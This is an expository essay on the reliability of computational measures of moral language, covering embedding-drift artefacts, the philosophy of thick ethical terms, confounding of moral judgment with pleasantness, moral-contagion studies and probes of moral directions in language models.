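The researchers took equal samples of English fiction for each year of the twentieth century, grouped them by decade, and measured how far each word's vector moved from one decade to the next. They then shuffled the texts across the decades and repeated the measurement. After shuffling, every decade contains the same mixture of texts, so no word can really change its meaning from one decade to the next. But the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 before shuffling and −0.747 after. In a regression,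 frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real decades and 56% in the shuffled ones.

Most of the supposed law was therefore an artefact. The control also weakened the other two laws, that words with several meanings change faster and that typical members of a category change more slowly.

The artefact arises because two estimates of the same vector rarely agree exactly. If both estimates have length 1 and are independent draws with average **μ**, their expected cosine is |**μ**|², and

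expected cosine distance = 1 − |**μ**|² = the sum of the variances of their coordinates

The average cosine distance between two estimates of a word's vector is above zero whenever the estimates vary, even if the word hasn't changed. Suppose each estimate is 30 degrees to the left or right of the word's true direction, with equal probability. Two independent estimates coincide half the time and are 60 degrees apart the other half, which is a cosine distance of 0.5, so their average distance is (0 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.25. Rare words have noisier vectors, so they appear to change more.

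Moral curves are less vulnerable to noise because they measure movement in a particular direction, and chance should move a word toward virtue about as often as toward vice. But noise can pull a score toward the middle. Suppose a word is 1.0 from the vice centroid and 1.4 from the virtue centroid, which gives it a 0.60 probability of vice. If an error of length 2 moves the word at right angles to the lines joining it to the centroids, the distances become 2.24 and 2.44 by Pythagoras, and the probability falls to 0.55. If the oldest decades have the noisiest vectors, a word that writers always condemned equally will appear to start near the border between virtue and vice and move further into vice.

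Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured how much a word's neighbours depend on which documents are in a collection. They trained embeddings 50 times for each combination of six collections, four algorithms and three ways of preparing the documents. Shuffling the documents added little variation, but drawing a new random sample each time added a good deal.

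In a collection of decisions from a United States federal appeals court, the words nearest to "abortion" differed between runs. They concerned dates, viability and surgery in one run, jails, visits and pain in another, and family members and body parts in a third. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging results over about 20 random samples of the documents.

That collection contains about 20 million words, which is more than COHA has for any decade before 1850. Moral scores should be steadier than lists of neighbours, because they compare a word with the average of many seed words and because Google's data contain much more text per decade. But nobody can resample the books in Google's public data, which consist of short phrases with no record of which book each came from. Resampling the phrases instead would understate the uncertainty, because it can't show how the scores change when a whole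 book, or all of Upton Sinclair's books, are missing.

### What can a shuffled control rule out?

Xie and colleagues also used a shuffled control, but they shuffled each word's 20 decade scores instead of the texts. They did this 1,000 times, each time rerunning the regression that linked abstractness to growing moral relevance. The link disappeared, so it depends on the real order of the decades. They did not apply this control to the curve for "slavery".

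The table shows whether a trend with a given cause would survive each kind of shuffling. It assumes that each decade keeps its original amount of text after shuffling, whereas *Outta Control* uses equal samples.

| Cause of the trend | After shuffling the scores | After shuffling the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' attitudes changed | Disappears | Disappears |
| The word's meaning changed | Disappears | Disappears |
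| The mix of books changed | Disappears | Disappears |
| Early decades have less text and noisier vectors | Disappears | Remains |

Shuffling the scores can show that a trend is too regular to be random fluctuation, but it removes every kind of trend, so it can't identify the cause. Shuffling the texts can expose a trend that comes from the amount of text alone. A researcher still has to read passages and compare genres to separate changes in attitudes from changes in word meanings and in the books sampled.

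### What survives of the slavery curve?

The curve for "slavery" starts near the border between virtue and vice in the 1800s and moves gradually toward the centre of vice, with a drop around the 1860s. A change in meaning is unlikely to explain much of this, because the word kept its main meaning throughout, although writers also used it for political subjection and, later, for badly paid work.

The starting score for "slavery" is doubtful. British campaigners had turned public opinion against the slave trade by the time Parliament abolished it in 1807, so a score near the border is weak evidence that writers of that decade were undecided. Books about slavery also discussed duty and obedience, which the 2009 dictionary counts as virtues. Scanning errors may also have made the early vectors noisier. Pechenick and colleagues found that scanners often misread the long *s* of old printing as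 *f*, turning "said" into "faid", so some early mentions of "slavery" are probably in the data as "flavery". The model's steady accuracy on dictionary words suggests that noise was not severe overall, but it could still have shifted the score for this word.

The drop in the 1860s is weak evidence of a sudden change in attitude, because accounts of the American Civil War could also have caused it. The volume of English text in Google Books fell during the war. Between the 1830s and the 1860s, "Union", "Confederate" and "General" became more common, while "church", "God" and "religion" became less common. Defenders of slavery also had less reason to write about it after abolition in 1865, so the score could have fallen even if none of them had changed their minds.

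The long decline is more credible. Scientific articles rarely mention slavery, so their growing share of the sample can't explain much of the decline, and random errors would be unlikely to move the score in the same direction for most of two centuries. The curve is therefore some evidence that books came to present slavery as worse, though it can't show when the change happened or how large it was.

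The decline could still come partly from early vectors being noisier. A researcher could test this by retraining the 1990s embeddings on only as much text as Google has for the 1800s. If "slavery" moved back toward the border, at least part of the decline would be an artefact of the small number of early books.

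## Do moral words say more than that a speaker approves?

A writer who called slavery wicked in 1860 disapproved of it. Philosophers disagree about whether he also said something about slavery that could be true or false. If he only expressed disapproval, a program that scores such words can record only attitudes. If moral words also describe, the score mixes the writer's attitude with a description of the act. Two books could then get the same score because their authors shared an attitude or because they wrote about the same sort of act.

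### Words that express or stir attitudes

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing more than "You stole that money". He thought the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks. In his view, "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact, so it is neither true nor false. Philosophers call this view emotivism.

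Emotivism holds that moral statements express attitudes rather than report them. A person who says "I am bored" reports boredom, while a person who yawns expresses it without stating anything. Ayer thought "Tolerance is a virtue" expresses approval in the way a yawn expresses boredom. He rejected the view that moral statements report attitudes because a person can admit, without contradiction, to sometimes approving of what is wrong.

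Ayer did allow "wrong" one factual use, to say that a kind of conduct offends the moral sense of a particular society. A curve tracking moral sentiment in old books can support claims of that kind, so an emotivist need not object to measuring it. He would object only if someone took the curve as evidence that slavery really was wrong.

People argue about morality, which is hard to explain if moral words only express approval or disapproval. On that view, a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice have stated nothing, so they haven't contradicted each other. Ayer accepted this and replied that such arguments are really about facts, such as the effects of an action. Stevenson gave a more plausible answer in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). If one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert, they may agree on all the facts and still disagree,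 because each is trying to change what the other wants. Stevenson thought that moral disagreement works the same way, and that telling a man he oughtn't to steal is an attempt to make him disapprove of stealing.

Moral words suit this purpose because they have emotive meaning, a tendency to produce feelings in people that a word acquires through its history. Stevenson gives the example of a man who calls Miss Jones, aged 59, an "old maid". He may mean no harm, but she will feel insulted, and "elderly spinster" would have been safer. Stevenson says the two phrases differ only in emotive meaning.

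Emotivists can distinguish moral approval from liking by the kind of attitude involved, so they don't have to reduce moral valence to pleasantness. In what he called rough examples, Stevenson said that someone who likes a thing is disappointed when it does badly, while someone who morally approves of it is indignant or shocked. A program would then have to distinguish indignation from disappointment, which is hard when writers use many of the same unpleasant words for both.

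### Can we separate the description from the attitude?

Ayer and Stevenson wrote mostly about thin terms such as "good" and "wrong". Thick terms, such as "courageous" and "cruel", also describe what they evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, by Pekka Väyrynen, a party to the dispute, finds an early version of this distinction in R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare held that moral judgments guide choices much as commands do, a view called prescriptivism. He thought a thick term combines such a prescription with a description, and that we can in principle separate the two.

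Sets of words that seem to share a description show what this separation would look like.

| Word | Description | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| firm | doesn't change his mind under pressure | approval |
| obstinate | doesn't change his mind under pressure | disapproval |
| pig-headed | doesn't change his mind under pressure | contempt |

If the table is right, anyone can learn a word's description and add whatever attitude they like. This would also make measurement easier, because subtracting the vector for "firm" from the vector for "obstinate" should leave little except disapproval.

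But "firm" and "obstinate" may not describe the same thing. "She was firm without being obstinate" is a sensible compliment. Suppose a judge rejects five requests to reopen a case. He is firm if the requests were frivolous, but obstinate if they contained strong new evidence. To choose the right word, we have to decide whether he had good reason to change his mind, which is already an evaluation.

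In 1981, John McDowell objected to the view that a moral word means a description plus an attitude. He asked readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't understand what its members admire. If the view were right, the outsider could learn the description alone and correctly apply the community's word for the virtue to new cases. McDowell thought this impossible, because the cases may have nothing in common except what the insiders see in them. Cruelty, for example, includes beating a dog, mocking a stammer and ignoring a frightened child, and it is hard to say what these share without using "cruel" or a word like it.

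A program that finds new words close to "cruel" in an embedding isn't a counterexample to McDowell, even if it seems to succeed as an outsider. It learned from texts in which insiders also wrote "heartless" and "brutal", so the similarities it uses may themselves be evaluative.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in 2009 that a thick term can have separate parts even if McDowell is right about the outsider. On their analysis, to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good and that it has some distributive properties that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning doesn't specify those properties, so an outsider who doesn't know which ones the insiders think good can't apply the word, even though "good" is a distinct part of its meaning.

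We could similarly analyse "obstinate" as roughly "bad for refusing to change one's mind despite good reasons". This analysis contains an overall evaluation, "bad", and a smaller one, "good reasons", inside the description. McDowell's argument therefore refutes the simple table above, but it doesn't show that thick terms have no parts. It does suggest that we can't replace moral judgment with a list of neutral descriptions when deciding where a word applies.

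### What "virtuous" and "dishonourable" tell us about an act

Suppose someone wrote in a letter in 1820 that an officer's conduct was virtuous. We learn that the writer approved of it, but very little about what the officer did, because the word fits most kinds of good conduct. He may have paid a debt, nursed a sick friend or kept his temper. "Virtuous" does express more than approval, though. It suggests good character and not just a good result, and in older writing about women it often meant "chaste".

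If the letter calls the conduct dishonourable, we learn more. The officer probably broke his word, cheated at cards, ran from danger or refused a duel. We have to know the code to draw these conclusions. Gentlemen who treated gambling losses as debts of honour thought it a disgrace to leave them unpaid, but they could pay the tailor late. Someone who knew only that "dishonourable" expresses disapproval would not understand why the two debts were treated differently.

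Now suppose that the officer refused a duel, and that a reader of the letter thinks duelling is barbaric. Can she agree that the refusal was dishonourable? An argument that Philippa Foot gave in 1958 helps to show what is at stake. Foot claimed that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Since "rude" condemns, this would take us from a plain fact to an evaluation, which Hare and the emotivists thought impossible. An argument about the officer can take the same form:

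1. He refused a challenge that the honour code required him to accept.
2. So he acted dishonourably.
3. So what he did was bad in some way.

The reader accepts the first line and rejects the third, so she has to reject a step between them. She can say that refusing was not dishonourable, which treats real badness as part of the word's meaning. On that reading, if she rejects the whole code, the word applies to nothing, much as "sinful" might for an atheist. Or she can use the code's standard without sharing its attitude and say, "Yes, it was dishonourable, and good for him."

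Both replies are natural English, so someone who rejects the honour code can still apply the word "dishonourable", at least if she makes clear that she is judging by the code. The fixed phrase "dishonourable discharge" works similarly, since a speaker can say without contradiction that a soldier received one for an admirable act. Someone who rejects the code can also keep the condemnation but change the standard, by saying that shooting a man over an insult is the really dishonourable act. A word-counting program would count "dishonourable" as a vice word in all these sentences, although "good for him" is praise.

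Hare made a forceful reply to Foot in 1963, using ethnic slurs as his example. If her argument worked for "rude", it would also work for a slur, and anyone who accepted that a man belonged to a certain group would have to accept the slur and the contempt that goes with it. Foot's defenders can answer that refusing to use a word doesn't make it false. A person who won't say "prune" still has to admit that a dried plum is one. This answer works for "prune", but it works for "dishonourable" only if the word can be true of an act that isn't bad at all. In that case the step from the second line to the third fails, and so does Foot's argument from fact to evaluation.

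Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick", held in 1985 that thick concepts both depend on how the world is and give people reasons to act. He imagined a society that had never questioned its practices, whose members could know that their thick terms applied to certain acts. If they began to ask whether their way of life was good, they might give up those terms and so lose that knowledge. But the reader who hates duelling hasn't obviously lost any knowledge, since she may still know exactly which refusals the officers will call dishonourable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can keep a concept but use it differently, or stop using it.

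Eklund (2011) discusses "objectionable" concepts, which presuppose false evaluative claims. He argues that it is wrong to treat the words for these concepts as applying to nothing. The standard examples are "chaste" and "lewd", and for the reader of the letter "dishonourable" is another.

### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

Simon Blackburn argued in 1992 that the attitude we associate with a thick term may come from how people use it. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Blackburn also had a moral reason for separating description from attitude. Some people apply "cute" to grown women and admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. He argued that to criticise that admiration, we must be able to identify what they admire without admiring it ourselves.

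The examples of "frugal" and "cute" don't settle whether a word's descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. A word such as "frugal" can have a fixed positive meaning even if a speaker overrides it in an unusual setting. People who think the two parts are inseparable can also accept that "cute" implies something about a childlike appearance, but deny that this ever deserves admiration in an adult.

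Väyrynen argued in a 2013 book that the evaluation is a normal background implication of using a thick term, not part of the term's meaning. Listeners assume it because they know that people around them rarely use such words neutrally. One of his two kinds of evidence comes from people who object to praising sexual restraint. They are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", and also "Isolde isn't chaste", "Is Isolde chaste?" and "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". The last three don't state that she is chaste, yet all of them seem to convey that chastity is good. A denial or a question doesn't usually convey what the original sentence literally states.

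Brent Kyle explains this differently. If being chaste includes being good, people who reject the evaluation think that nobody is chaste, so they avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste just as they avoid asking whether she is a witch (not Kyle's example). He needs a separate explanation for "Isolde isn't chaste", which he thinks suggests that she is unchaste. Väyrynen's account covers all the cases with one mechanism, which makes it simpler but not necessarily true.

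His second kind of evidence is that a speaker can sometimes set the evaluation aside. Someone might complain that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope it will be lewd next year. If "lewd" literally meant something bad, this would be an odd hope. People who think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning can reply that the speaker isn't using the word literally.

"He was not cruel" conveys disapproval of cruelty just as "He was cruel" does. A dictionary that ignores "not" misclassifies how the sentence describes the man but may still get the writer's attitude toward cruelty right. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the researcher is measuring how the text portrays him or what its author condemns.

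### Can a speaker take the evaluation back?

A speaker can usually withdraw something that a sentence only hints at. "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some were left, but the speaker can add that she may have eaten them all. Philosophers call this kind of hint a conversational implicature, and Blackburn sometimes suggests that thick terms convey evaluation in this way. By contrast, "He is a bachelor, but I'm not saying he is unmarried" is a contradiction.

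Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, used this difference to test 12 thick terms. They recruited 868 English speakers online and excluded 89 who failed a training round. Participants read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). Each participant saw only one of the seven kinds of sentence in the table.

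| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's literal meaning, as in a couch that isn't furniture | 7.33 |
| The evaluation in a negative term, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| The evaluation in a negative term, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a positive term, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a positive term, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| A hint that a phrase usually carries, as with "some" | 3.04 |
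| A hint that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

The evaluation in a thick term is clearly harder to take back than a hint. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their data favour the view that the evaluation is part of the term's meaning, although the combined ratings for positive and negative terms were slightly lower than those for literal meaning. The difference came from the positive terms. "Virtuous" averaged 6.09 for behaviour and 5.80 for character, compared with 8.05 and 7.88 for "cruel".

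The gap may exist because people can easily think of harmful honesty or foolish courage, but not of good cruelty. If so, it should be smaller when the words describe a person's character, because an honest person is admirable even if honesty sometimes does harm. It was a little smaller, but not significantly so. Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that participants may have judged speakers more harshly for withdrawing an insult than for withdrawing a compliment, in which case some of the ratings reflect views about politeness as well as what the words mean.

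Participants disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Ratings for "honest" behaviour averaged 5.12 with a standard deviation of 3.07, larger than the 2.58 expected if participants had picked numbers at random. Many of them must have chosen ratings near one end of the scale or the other, so the average doesn't mean they agreed that the sentence is half a contradiction. The comparison with literal meaning also depends on only four sentences. One of them, about a lake, averaged 6.10, almost the same as "virtuous", while the other three average 7.75.

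The choice of test words matters more for "dishonourable". Willemsen and Reuter deliberately left out terms whose evaluation many people reject, such as those connected with religion and sexual morality. This made the test cleaner, but it removed the cases that Väyrynen's argument depends on. Hardly anyone objects to disapproving of cruelty, so an experiment on "cruel" can't show what people do when they reject a word's evaluation.

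The experiment also tested only direct withdrawal. Willemsen and Reuter say Väyrynen treats the evaluation as a conversational implicature, a view their results would count against. But in the encyclopedia, he says it is not one, because speakers can't withdraw it directly. He expects the sentence about Amy to sound bad and the one about the carnival to sound acceptable. The participants never saw a sentence like the carnival one.

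### Do people use evaluative adjectives differently?

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked for a pattern in ordinary usage that would distinguish evaluation from pleasant or unpleasant associations. Sentiment dictionaries don't make this distinction. In the one the researchers examined, "sunny" and "honest" both score +0.76, and "moldy" and "rude" both score −0.71. But people say "truly honest" more readily than "truly sunny", so the researchers counted how often 45 adjectives follow "truly" and "really" in a large collection of contemporary American English.

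Each adjective gets a score of

eval = ½ × (T / average T + R / average R)

where T is the share of the adjective's uses that follow "truly", R is the share that follow "really", and the averages are over all 45 adjectives. For "courageous", T is 2.74 per thousand and R is 4.22, while the averages are 0.836 and 5.60. The score is therefore ½ × (3.28 + 0.75), or 2.02. Dividing by the averages stops the much commoner "really" from dominating the result.

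| Kind of adjective | Examples | Average score | Uses after "very", per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | good, awful | 2.31 | 11.06 |
| Thick, not moral | delicious, boring | 1.75 | 15.52 |
| Thick, moral | honest, cruel | 0.99 | 28.43 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant association only | sunny, empty | 0.25 | 9.13 |
| Descriptive | narrow, wooden | 0.22 | 14.11 |

The thin and thick adjectives scored much higher than the rest, and "very" showed no such pattern. Reuter and colleagues fitted a model that used the score to predict whether an adjective is evaluative. After they left out two outliers, "awful" and "disgusting", the model classified 39 of 43 adjectives correctly (90.7%), compared with 55.8% for always choosing the larger group. It misclassified "cruel", "friendly", "rich" and "loud".

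This is promising because it separates "honest" from "sunny", which a sentiment dictionary can't do. But the researchers sorted the thick, thin and merely pleasant or unpleasant words partly by their own intuitions, and they report no test of the model's accuracy on a separate set of words. When they applied it to a few disputed words, it gave "lewd", which philosophers often use as an example of a thick term, only an 8% chance of being evaluative, and "happy" a chance of nearly 100%. This may be because people rarely say "truly lewd", while "really happy" is a common phrase whether or not the speaker approves of anything.

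The score also doesn't distinguish moral evaluation from other kinds. "Funny" scores 1.98 and "boring" 1.78, compared with 1.14 for "honest" and 0.56 for "cruel". A program that used the score to select moral words would rank a comedy review above a report of torture. The method could help remove words like "sunny" from a moral dictionary, but someone would still have to decide which of the remaining words are about morality.

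### Why usage may not settle the dispute

The accounts of where the evaluation comes from do make different predictions about what people will say.

| Source of the evaluation | Is "cruel, but not bad in any way" acceptable? | Does the evaluation survive in "not cruel"? | Can a speaker set it aside indirectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of what the sentence states | No | Not without a further explanation | No, if the word is literal |
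| Conversational hint (Blackburn, at times) | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Something the word takes for granted, as "regret" does with a past act | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Normal background of using the word (Väyrynen) | No | Yes | Yes |

Willemsen and Reuter's results are strong evidence against the view in the second row, but the views in the other rows all predict that a direct denial will sound wrong. The last column could help to distinguish between those views, but people's intuitions about such sentences are less firm, and each side can explain away an awkward example by saying that the speaker wasn't being literal.

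People who think a thick term's meaning has separable parts and people who think it doesn't can both accept the first row, because "cruel, but not bad" sounds wrong to both. The corpus study doesn't help decide who is right either, because "truly" could strengthen a separate evaluative part or a single indivisible concept.

Emotivism doesn't need its own row in the table, because Ayer and Stevenson made a claim about what an evaluation is, while the table covers how a word conveys one. An emotivist can agree that disapproval is part of the meaning of "cruel" and add that disapproval is a feeling, not a belief. Someone who thinks there are moral facts will agree that "Lying is wrong, but I have nothing against it" sounds strange, because people who believe something is wrong usually disapprove of it. Both expect writers to use "wrong" in much the same sentences, so an embedding trained on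 those sentences will look the same whichever view is right.

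## Do the scores separate moral judgment from pleasantness?

Disapproving of cruelty is different from dreading cancer, but a score computed from text may not reflect that difference. Most wrongs are also unpleasant, so a score could agree with people's moral judgments and still measure only pleasantness.

### The largest dimension of connotation

Early research on connotation gives a reason to suspect that the scores mix moral judgment with pleasantness. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) asked people to rate concepts on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "good–bad", "strong–weak" and "fast–slow". They then used factor analysis to find which scales rose and fell together. The largest dimension was evaluation, which runs from good to bad. It included moral scales such as "kind–cruel" and "honest–dishonest" as well as scales of pleasantness such as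 "pleasant–unpleasant" and "sweet–sour".

If connotation has this structure, the main contrast in a varied set of words is probably general evaluation, of which moral evaluation is only one part. Subtracting the average embedding of vice words from that of virtue words may also capture more than morality, because the two lists differ in general goodness too.

The 1957 result doesn't show that people confuse moral judgment with pleasantness. In a study like this, people rate every concept on every scale, so they may have to decide whether a boulder is honest or dishonest. Since there is no literal answer, they may fall back on whether they like boulders, which would make the scales correlate more strongly than they would for people or actions. Two scales can also correlate across many concepts even when people can tell them apart, as they do when they find sour milk unpleasant but not immoral.

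### How pleasantness gets into the measures

Researchers have also built pleasantness into moral measures, often without meaning to. The eMFD takes the sign of each word from a sentiment tool, and most of the verbs used to build MoralDirection come from a ranking of how strongly verbs are associated with positive and negative words. *BERT has a Moral Compass* hypothesized that its moral scores would match that ranking, so it counted agreement with general positivity as success.

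Xie and colleagues used pleasantness at two points, one of which was when they chose emotionally neutral words as examples of moral irrelevance. They could have kept emotion and morality apart by choosing irrelevant words with the same spread of pleasantness as the moral words. "Dessert", "sunshine", "earthquake" and "cancer" would have been good examples. With enough words like these, the model couldn't have separated moral words from irrelevant ones by emotion alone.

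The virtue–vice scores have a published correlation of 0.43 with pleasantness ratings across 12,293 words. These include morally irrelevant words, because the second tier of the model places every word between virtue and vice, even "dessert". Since the correlation mixes morally relevant and irrelevant words, it can't show whether the scores partly measure pleasantness. The correlation among the irrelevant words alone would be more useful. If "dessert" leans toward virtue and "earthquake" toward vice, and hundreds of similar words follow the pattern, the scores partly measure pleasantness.

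In a more recent study, *Explainable Moral Values*, Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024) used emotion to check their labels. They had Mistral-7B, a small language model, write 10,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of ten values and violations such as fairness, loyalty, cheating and oppression. They showed the model example sentences for one of the ten, asked for another of the same kind, and gave it the same label as the examples. After discarding faulty output, they had 6,844 sentences but no human judgments of whether each one matched its label.

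Lazzari and colleagues computed the emotional polarity of the labelled sentences. It was positive on average for fairness and loyalty and lower for oppression and cheating, which they took as a sign that the labels were sensible. This check could reveal a serious mix-up, such as cheerful sentences labelled "oppression". But it could not distinguish a gloomy sentence about a flood from one about an assault under "harm", or show that a sentence about cheating had been mislabelled "oppression".

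These checks are defensible, but they set no upper limit on the correlation with pleasantness. People find wrongdoing unpleasant partly because it hurts someone and partly because they disapprove of it, so even a perfect measure of moral valence should correlate with pleasantness, and a correlation of zero would be a bad sign. But if 0.43 supports the method, 0.90 would seem to support it even more, although a score that matched pleasantness so closely would probably be measuring little else.

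### A test with four words

A researcher can separate moral judgment from pleasantness by comparing words that are about equally pleasant but differ morally. "Cruelty" and "cancer" are both very unpleasant, but only cruelty is wrong. "Kindness" and "dessert" are both pleasant, but only kindness is a virtue. The table gives invented scores from two programs.

| Word | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
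| kindness | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| dessert | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| cancer | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| cruelty | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Both programs rank the words in the same order (kindness, dessert, cancer, cruelty), and both would sort a list of virtues and vices correctly. In program A, kindness scores 0.8 above dessert, dessert 0.2 above cancer, and cancer 0.8 above cruelty. In program B, those differences are 0.1, 1.4 and 0.1, so program B measures pleasantness with a slight moral adjustment.

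Four words are too few for a good test, because they differ in ways other than morality and pleasantness. A program could separate cruelty from cancer, for example, by detecting that cruelty is something people do. A better list would include unpleasant conduct that isn't immoral, such as clumsiness. It would also match the words for how common and how abstract they are, since both properties affect embeddings.

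### Taking pleasantness out of a correlation

Matching discards many words. Partial correlation uses all of them, by estimating how closely two things would still be related among items of equal pleasantness. Let *s* be the program's score, *m* people's moral judgment and *p* pleasantness. Then

r(s,m | p) = (r(s,m) − r(s,p) × r(m,p)) / √((1 − r(s,p)²) × (1 − r(m,p)²))

Suppose that a program's scores correlate with moral judgments at 0.78 and with pleasantness at 0.80, and that moral judgments correlate with pleasantness at 0.85. These numbers are invented, although the first happens to be MoralDirection's correlation with the German students. The formula gives

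(0.78 − 0.80 × 0.85) / √(0.36 × 0.2775) = 0.10 / 0.316

or about 0.32. A score that had no connection with moral judgment except through pleasantness would already reach a correlation of 0.68. The actual score explains 61% of the variation in moral judgments when considered alone (0.78²), but only 10% of the variation that pleasantness leaves unexplained.

The remaining 0.32 is also uncertain. With 117 actions, the number of questions in the tests of MoralDirection, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.47. With 30 actions, the interval would include zero.

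Errors in the pleasantness ratings also make the formula subtract too little. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.90, the usual correction would divide both correlations that involve pleasantness by √0.90. Those correlations would rise to 0.84 and 0.90, and the partial correlation would fall from 0.32 to 0.10. At a reliability of about 0.87, the partial correlation would be zero. A researcher who reports a small partial correlation therefore also needs to report the reliability of the pleasantness ratings.

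The formula can also subtract too much. Someone may rate "torture" as unpleasant partly because it is wrong, so removing pleasantness also removes some moral judgment. Nobody can say in general whether this error is larger than the opposite one. A program that kept a substantial correlation after the subtraction would have passed a hard test, but a program that lost its whole correlation might still have been measuring something moral.

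A brief search of preprints found no study that applies either test to a moral dictionary or to word embeddings, though the search was too narrow to rule one out. Some historical and word-association studies come close. The growth in moral concern that Leach and colleagues found in books mostly remained after they controlled for positive language, and the Moral Association Graph did much better with moral words than with emotion words. But the first result is about change over time and the second is about moral relevance, so neither shows whether a program gives "cancer" a better moral score than "cruelty".

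### Moral words, emotional words and retweets

Researchers have tried harder to separate morality from emotion when studying why people share messages. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They sorted words using a moral dictionary and an emotion dictionary. Words only in the first were "distinctly moral", words only in the second were "distinctly emotional", and words in both, such as "hate", were "moral-emotional".

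They then fitted a regression that predicted a message's retweet count from the number of words of each kind it contained. The table gives incidence rate ratios, the factor by which one more word multiplies the expected number of retweets. A ratio of 1.19 means 19% more retweets, and 1.00 means no difference.

| Topic | Distinctly moral | Distinctly emotional | Moral-emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
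| Gun control | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets on every topic. Brady and colleagues conclude that the spread of moral messages is distinct from that of emotional ones. Their table supports this for gun control and climate change, where moral-emotional words were associated with clearly more retweets than emotional words were. For same-sex marriage, the values are nearly the same, at 1.17 for moral-emotional words and 1.15 for emotional ones.

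Even the clear differences may arise because the words on both lists express stronger emotions. "Hate" is a strong word, while an emotion dictionary also contains many mild ones. Any comparison with emotional words as a group also depends on how many sad words the group includes, because words expressing sadness went with 27% fewer retweets on average. To show that morality makes the difference, a researcher would have to compare moral and non-moral words that are equally unpleasant and equally intense.

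Brady and colleagues also divided the moral-emotional words into positive and negative ones. Negative words went with more retweets of tweets about climate change (a ratio of 1.31) but fewer of tweets about same-sex marriage (0.87), where the ratio for positive words was 1.92. They point out that most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time supported it, for example with the hashtag "#lovewins". So people didn't simply share whatever was most unpleasant. However, the words were divided by positive and negative emotion, so the sign of a moral word still came from its general valence.

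### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results with the original data, then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. Without controls for things like the number of followers, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, those about COVID-19 (a ratio of 1.15) and the Mueller report (1.28). They could apply the original study's controls only to those two. With these controls, the ratio hardly changed for the Mueller report but fell to 1.01 for COVID-19.

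Burton and colleagues then replaced the moral-emotional words with an absurd measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occurred in a tweet. Higher counts predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and the count was a better predictor than moral-emotional words alone in five of the six. They argue that in such large and messy data, almost any property of a text can correlate with sharing, so a correlation is poor evidence for a psychological theory.

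This doesn't show that the moral effect is false. Letter counts may be a proxy for something that does affect sharing, such as tweet length or the use of "you", but moral-emotional words may be a proxy for something else too. The results also depend on the choice of controls, and reasonable researchers choose differently. When Burton and colleagues ran many defensible versions of the analysis on their three largest collections, the typical effect of moral-emotional words was positive in two and slightly negative in the third, which contained tweets about the #MeToo movement.

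Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a new, preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages. Each extra moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, and found an average increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). Measuring moral-emotional content with the language model GPT-3.5 instead of a dictionary gave a similar result.

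The reply is a good answer to the charge that the effect depends on a lucky choice of data or controls, but a weaker answer to the letter test, because a correlation can recur in dozens of studies and still have a cause that every researcher overlooked. The 12% figure also can't separate moral judgment from pleasantness, because it concerns words that are both moral and emotional. Separating them would take a comparison with equally strong nonmoral emotional words, which is still missing.

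### Moral rules and other rules

Two studies from 2026 look for the difference between moral judgment and pleasantness inside language models. As a model processes a text, each layer represents the text so far as a vector called the hidden state. Researchers can average the hidden states for each of two sets of texts and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, as they do with word embeddings.

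*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It used about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation and about 200 about breaches of ordinary social norms. The direction for care, for example, runs from the average breach of a social norm to the average scenario about care. Breaches of social norms are a better comparison than neutral text because both sets of scenarios describe someone breaking a rule.

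All five foundations were separable from social norms in every base model (a model not further trained to follow instructions). The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, where 1 is roughly the typical spread within a group, so at the low end the groups overlapped almost completely. Yu and colleagues reported each result at the layer with the largest separation, after excluding layers where it was in the wrong direction. Picking the best layer makes the separation look somewhat larger than it would on new texts.

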